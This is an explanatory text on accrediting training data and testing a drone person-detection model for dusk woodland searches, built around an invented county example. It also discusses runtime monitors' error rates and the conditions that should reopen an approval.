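In an invented example, a state rescue agency has 30,000 pairs of colour and infrared images of people in open desert, taken by drones between 9 a.m. and 4 p.m. in summer. An authority has accredited them for training a model to find lost hikers there. A forested county wants to use them for searches at dusk.

The county first writes down the new intended use. The model will mark possible people on an operator's screen, using images from a drone flying at 40 to 60 metres over deciduous woodland in summer, from an hour before sunset to an hour after. The operator will check every mark, and ground teams will search the whole area anyway. The county would also like to rule out areas where the drone finds nobody, but lists this as a separate use because missing a person would then be far more serious.

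It then lists the differences.

| Difference | Old evidence that still counts | What the county must add |
|---|---|---|
| People are warmer than the ground; in the desert they were cooler | Sensor calibration, accuracy of labels | Infrared images with the contrast reversed |
| Leaves hide parts of people | Labels for fully visible people | Images of partly hidden people, and a rule for labelling them |
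| The light is poor | Checks on the infrared camera | Colour images taken at dusk |
| Deer are about | None | Flights over woodland without people, to count false alarms |

The coverage check is consistent with this list. The desert images include every combination of posture and flying height that the county expects, but none shows a person warmer than the ground, at any level of leaf cover. They therefore lack every combination of contrast and cover in the new mission.

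In a small probing test, volunteers hide in 60 places, ten in each of six conditions. The desert model finds people in 14 of the places. An engineer then inverts the infrared images so that warm people look dark, as they did in the desert, and the same model finds people in 41.

| Leaf cover | Found before sunset | Found after sunset |
|---|---|---|
| Under 20% | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 20–50% | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
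| Over 50% | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Ten trials are far too few for approval, since even ten successes are compatible with a miss rate of 26 per cent. But they are enough to show that the reversed contrast caused most of the trouble and that dense cover is a separate problem.

The county collects 1,500 woodland images, chosen to fill the missing combinations, and trains new models on the desert and woodland images together. To check whether the desert data help, it also trains some models on the woodland images alone. In development tests under light and moderate cover, the models trained on both sets find 98 per cent of people and the woodland-only models find 88 per cent, so adding the desert data improves detection. If the two results had been equal, there would have been no reason to accredit the desert data for this use.

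Next, the county looks for the level of leaf cover at which detection drops sharply, adding tests where the results change fastest. The share of people found falls from 94 per cent at 50 per cent cover to 61 per cent at 60 per cent cover. The drop comes at about the same level for every kind of model, and adding more images of dense woodland barely helps, probably because the leaves hide too much of the body. The county sets its limit at 45 per cent cover to allow for errors in its canopy map.

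To size the final test, the authority decides that 2 per cent of lost people is the most that the whole search may miss. It estimates that ground teams find four in five of the people the drone misses, so the drone may miss 0.02/0.2 = 10 per cent. (If the people hardest to see from the air are also hardest to find on foot, the estimate is too generous.) There are now four conditions, each with 46 hidden volunteers and one miss allowed. At eight volunteers an evening, the 184 trials take 23 evenings. The model misses this many:

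| Leaf cover | Before sunset | After sunset |
|---|---|---|
| Under 20% | 0 of 46 | 1 of 46 |
| 20–45% | 1 of 46 | 4 of 46 |

Pooling the results would give 6 misses in 184, which supports a rate of at most about 6 per cent. But 4 misses in 46 are compatible with a rate of 19 per cent in that condition, so the authority can't approve the whole request. Flights over empty woodland produce a few false alarms an hour, mostly deer, which the operator can manage. The authority decides each part separately:

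- **Approval with limits** for marking people under light cover, and under moderate cover before sunset. It covers the desert data only in combination with the woodland images and the inverted infrared.
- **More data** for moderate cover after sunset, followed by a new test with new volunteers.
- **Refusal** for cover above 45 per cent.
- **Refusal** for crossing areas off the map. No ground team would follow, so the drone could miss only 2 per cent, and the test would need at least 149 volunteers in each condition.

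Unrestricted approval would have required a pass in every condition. Any later model trained on the approved data still has to pass the test, because accreditation shows only that a suitable model can be trained on the data.

### Monitors and their error rates

A limited approval works only if someone notices when the drone exceeds its limits. In their work on cameras that find runways, *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds of runtime monitor, which is software that checks a model while it operates. One checks the declared operating conditions, which for the drone would require a clock and a canopy map. An out-of-distribution monitor compares each image with the training data. An out-of-model-scope monitor looks for signs that the model is about to make a mistake, whether or not the image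 is unfamiliar. Dario and colleagues note that unfamiliarity is at best a rough guide to error, because models get some unfamiliar images right and some ordinary ones wrong.

*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) measured the difference for a widely used detector that found 64.3 per cent of people in ordinary photographs. Each monitor rejected images it classified as unsafe, with its threshold set to give a 5 per cent false-alarm rate on ordinary photographs. The table shows the share of people the detector found in the remaining images.

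| Monitor | Ordinary photographs | Rain, snow or fog | Average of six unfamiliar kinds of image |
|---|---|---|---|
| New monitor, trained on the detector's misses | 84.5% | 71.4% | 34.2% |
| Out-of-distribution, KNN | 65.1% | 68.3% | 32.8% |
| Out-of-distribution, ViM | 65.5% | 67.3% | 32.4% |
| Out-of-distribution, GRAM | 65.4% | 67.8% | 29.8% |

On ordinary photographs, the out-of-distribution monitors were hardly better than no monitor. The new monitor helped a great deal, but in the images it accepted, the detector still missed about one person in six, and more than one in four in bad weather. Someone also has to search the images the monitor rejects.

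Results for robots are similar. In one set of tests, *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) evaluated five out-of-distribution methods for detecting when a robot was failing at its task. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures flagged and the share of successes not flagged, was between 0.54 and 0.70, where 0.5 is chance. Suppose a monitor at the top of that range is right about 70 per cent of failures and 70 per cent of successes. If the model fails in 50 of 1,000 cases, the monitor catches 35 failures and raises 285 false alarms, so operators would probably soon ignore it.

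However, some false alarms about unfamiliar objects are useful. *SAM3-O2D2* (2026) describes a monitor set to wrongly reject 5 per cent of a detector's findings as unfamiliar. In most of those rejections (4.73 of the 5 percentage points), the detector had made a mistake, such as naming the wrong object. A monitor that is poor at recognising novelty can therefore still be good at recognising errors, so an authority should ask for its score on errors.

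The drone's monitoring should rely mainly on the clock and the map, because anyone can check them. They won't detect an undeclared condition such as smoke, so a learned monitor is worth adding if the final test measures how many misses it catches. DoD also wants testers to support automatic alerts and a way to return to an earlier version or a safer mode. For the drone, the safer mode would be plain video with no marks, so that the operator doesn't assume an unmarked screen means the wood is empty.

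### What should reopen the decision

An approval can go out of date even if nobody changes the system. Van Calster and colleagues describe EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths after heart surgery. At the start of a study covering 2001 to 2011, it predicted that 5.6 per cent of patients in Britain and Ireland would die, and 4.1 per cent did. By the end, it predicted 7.6 per cent, and 2.8 per cent died. Its ability to rank patients had not clearly declined, so a hospital that checked only the ranking would have missed the growing error.

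Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, most of whom work in the Pentagon's AI office, treat confidence in a system as valid only within its defined scope (*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, 2025). They call for reassessment at regular intervals, after major changes, and when someone identifies an unforeseen risk. DoD's manual likewise requires the programme manager to set criteria in advance for further testing after fielding. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) adds that detecting unfamiliar data can be a reason to retrain the model and revise its safety case, including the declared operating conditions.

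The county could reopen its approval after a change of camera, a retrained model, a new version of the dataset, or a summer in which the monitor raises far more alarms than it did in the test. Missed people are harder to count than alarms, because the county learns of a miss only if somebody else finds the person. It could hide ten volunteers each month and review the approval if the monitor misses three or more of them. This would trigger a review in about 7 per cent of months if the true miss rate were still 10 per cent, and in about 83 per cent of months if the rate had risen to 40 per cent.

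According to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), fielded models will encounter conditions missing from their training data. The report therefore calls for aircraft and other platforms to record those cases in a form that developers can use for retraining, and for testers to check each new model on both the old and new conditions. It also found that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing and sustaining AI. The county's drones could record every search, but the county should decide which searches go to the testers before any developer sees the images, because an image used for training can no longer be used in the independent test.
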